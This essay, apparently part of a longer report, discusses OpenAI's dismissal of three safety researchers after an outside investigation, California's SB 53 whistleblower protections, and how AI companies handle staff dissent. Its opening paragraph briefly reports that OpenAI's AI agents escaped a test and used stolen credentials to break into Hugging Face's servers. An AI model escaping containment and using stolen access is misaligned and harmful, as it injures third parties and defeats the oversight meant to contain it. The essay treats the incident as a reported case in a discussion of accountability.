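### The dismissals at OpenAI

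Employees who stay can do little good if they are afraid to speak. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked the outside evaluator METR to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on documenting the case that a model is safe. She had also coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* popularized.

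CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement about the dismissed researchers: "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations but did not disclose them. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

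Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He said he was told aloud, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain that she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

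Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Researchers catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. According to the letter, he worked with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They deny leaking a story about the company's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and point out that the story damaged their work.

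Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company may have good reasons for not publishing the details of an investigation into its staff, and an employee who cares about safety can still be careless with secrets. But the researchers made specific claims that OpenAI could have contradicted, and OpenAI's own claim was so general that they could hardly disprove it.

The effect on their former colleagues depends less on who is right. The researchers had been dealing with outsiders while, by their account, OpenAI was still writing the rules for doing so. They complain that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An employee who doesn't know where the line is will probably be overly cautious. She may not send an evaluator a worrying test result even if OpenAI would have allowed it, and the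 company may never find out that she held back. Even if OpenAI is right about the three, it could prevent much of this by publishing clear rules for working with outside evaluators, as Korbak and colleagues ask. They also want the company to keep its promise to give such evaluators continuing access like an employee's.

The dismissals look odd given that in September, Hubinger and other current employees publicly wrote that AI might kill everyone. According to paddo, two members of OpenAI's safety staff also posted, in a personal capacity, that AI companies should slow down. AI companies seem to tolerate employees who express general alarm, perhaps because their leaders often do the same. Outsiders can't check general alarm. They can learn much more from a particular test result or a record of who overruled whom, but these are usually confidential, so the employees with the most useful information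 take the greatest risk by sharing it.

### Protection for people who speak

Companies can silence former employees as well as current ones. Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly, to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who still thought it was worth staying. He found that the company wanted him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and that employees who said anything negative could lose vested stock worth millions of dollars. OpenAI had kept these agreements secret from current staff. He writes that this "broke my trust completely". The company began to undo the arrangement only after it became public and people inside and outside OpenAI objected. He points out that, under those terms, OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then pressured that person not to speak, even to the government.

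Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the signers of the 2024 letter objected that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California partly filled this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

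This law would help a safety researcher who discovered that her company was hiding a disastrous test result. It would do less for most of the people in this story. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably would not have counted as a protected employee. A general sense that the whole industry is moving too fast also doesn't count as a specific danger. The law doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so an employee who wants its protection has to take her evidence to a public authority, which may not have enough experts to understand it.

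### When unease among staff is a good sign

The public can learn more from what happens after employees object than from how many of them are unhappy. A company may have hundreds of anxious researchers and still release every model on schedule. If Anthropic's safety staff asked for the delay to the training of a recent model, and the company lost time by granting it, that delay is better evidence that staff concerns affect decisions than any number of worried posts. An outside evaluator could check for such effects by comparing employees' written objections with the decisions that followed. If the company had never changed a plan in response, its staff's discomfort would be having very little effect on its decisions.

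It is also encouraging when a company tolerates dissent that hurts it. While Anthropic was preparing to go public, Hubinger said openly that it had no plan for the most important problem it faces, and the company didn't stop him. This hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt most companies, because its reputation rests partly on being frank about danger. Amodei also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but paddo thinks this "cost nothing and changed nothing", since Amodei wanted to keep training models and Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary. A harder test would be whether the company also tolerated an employee who gave evaluators evidence against releasing a model it badly needed to sell.

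The Anthropic employees who agreed with Coxon made the company look worse than rivals whose staff kept quiet. But employees may keep quiet because they have no objections, because their managers already listen to them, or because they have seen colleagues lose their jobs. If customers and politicians punish companies for visible dissent without asking why employees elsewhere are silent, executives will have a good reason to hire people who are never troubled.
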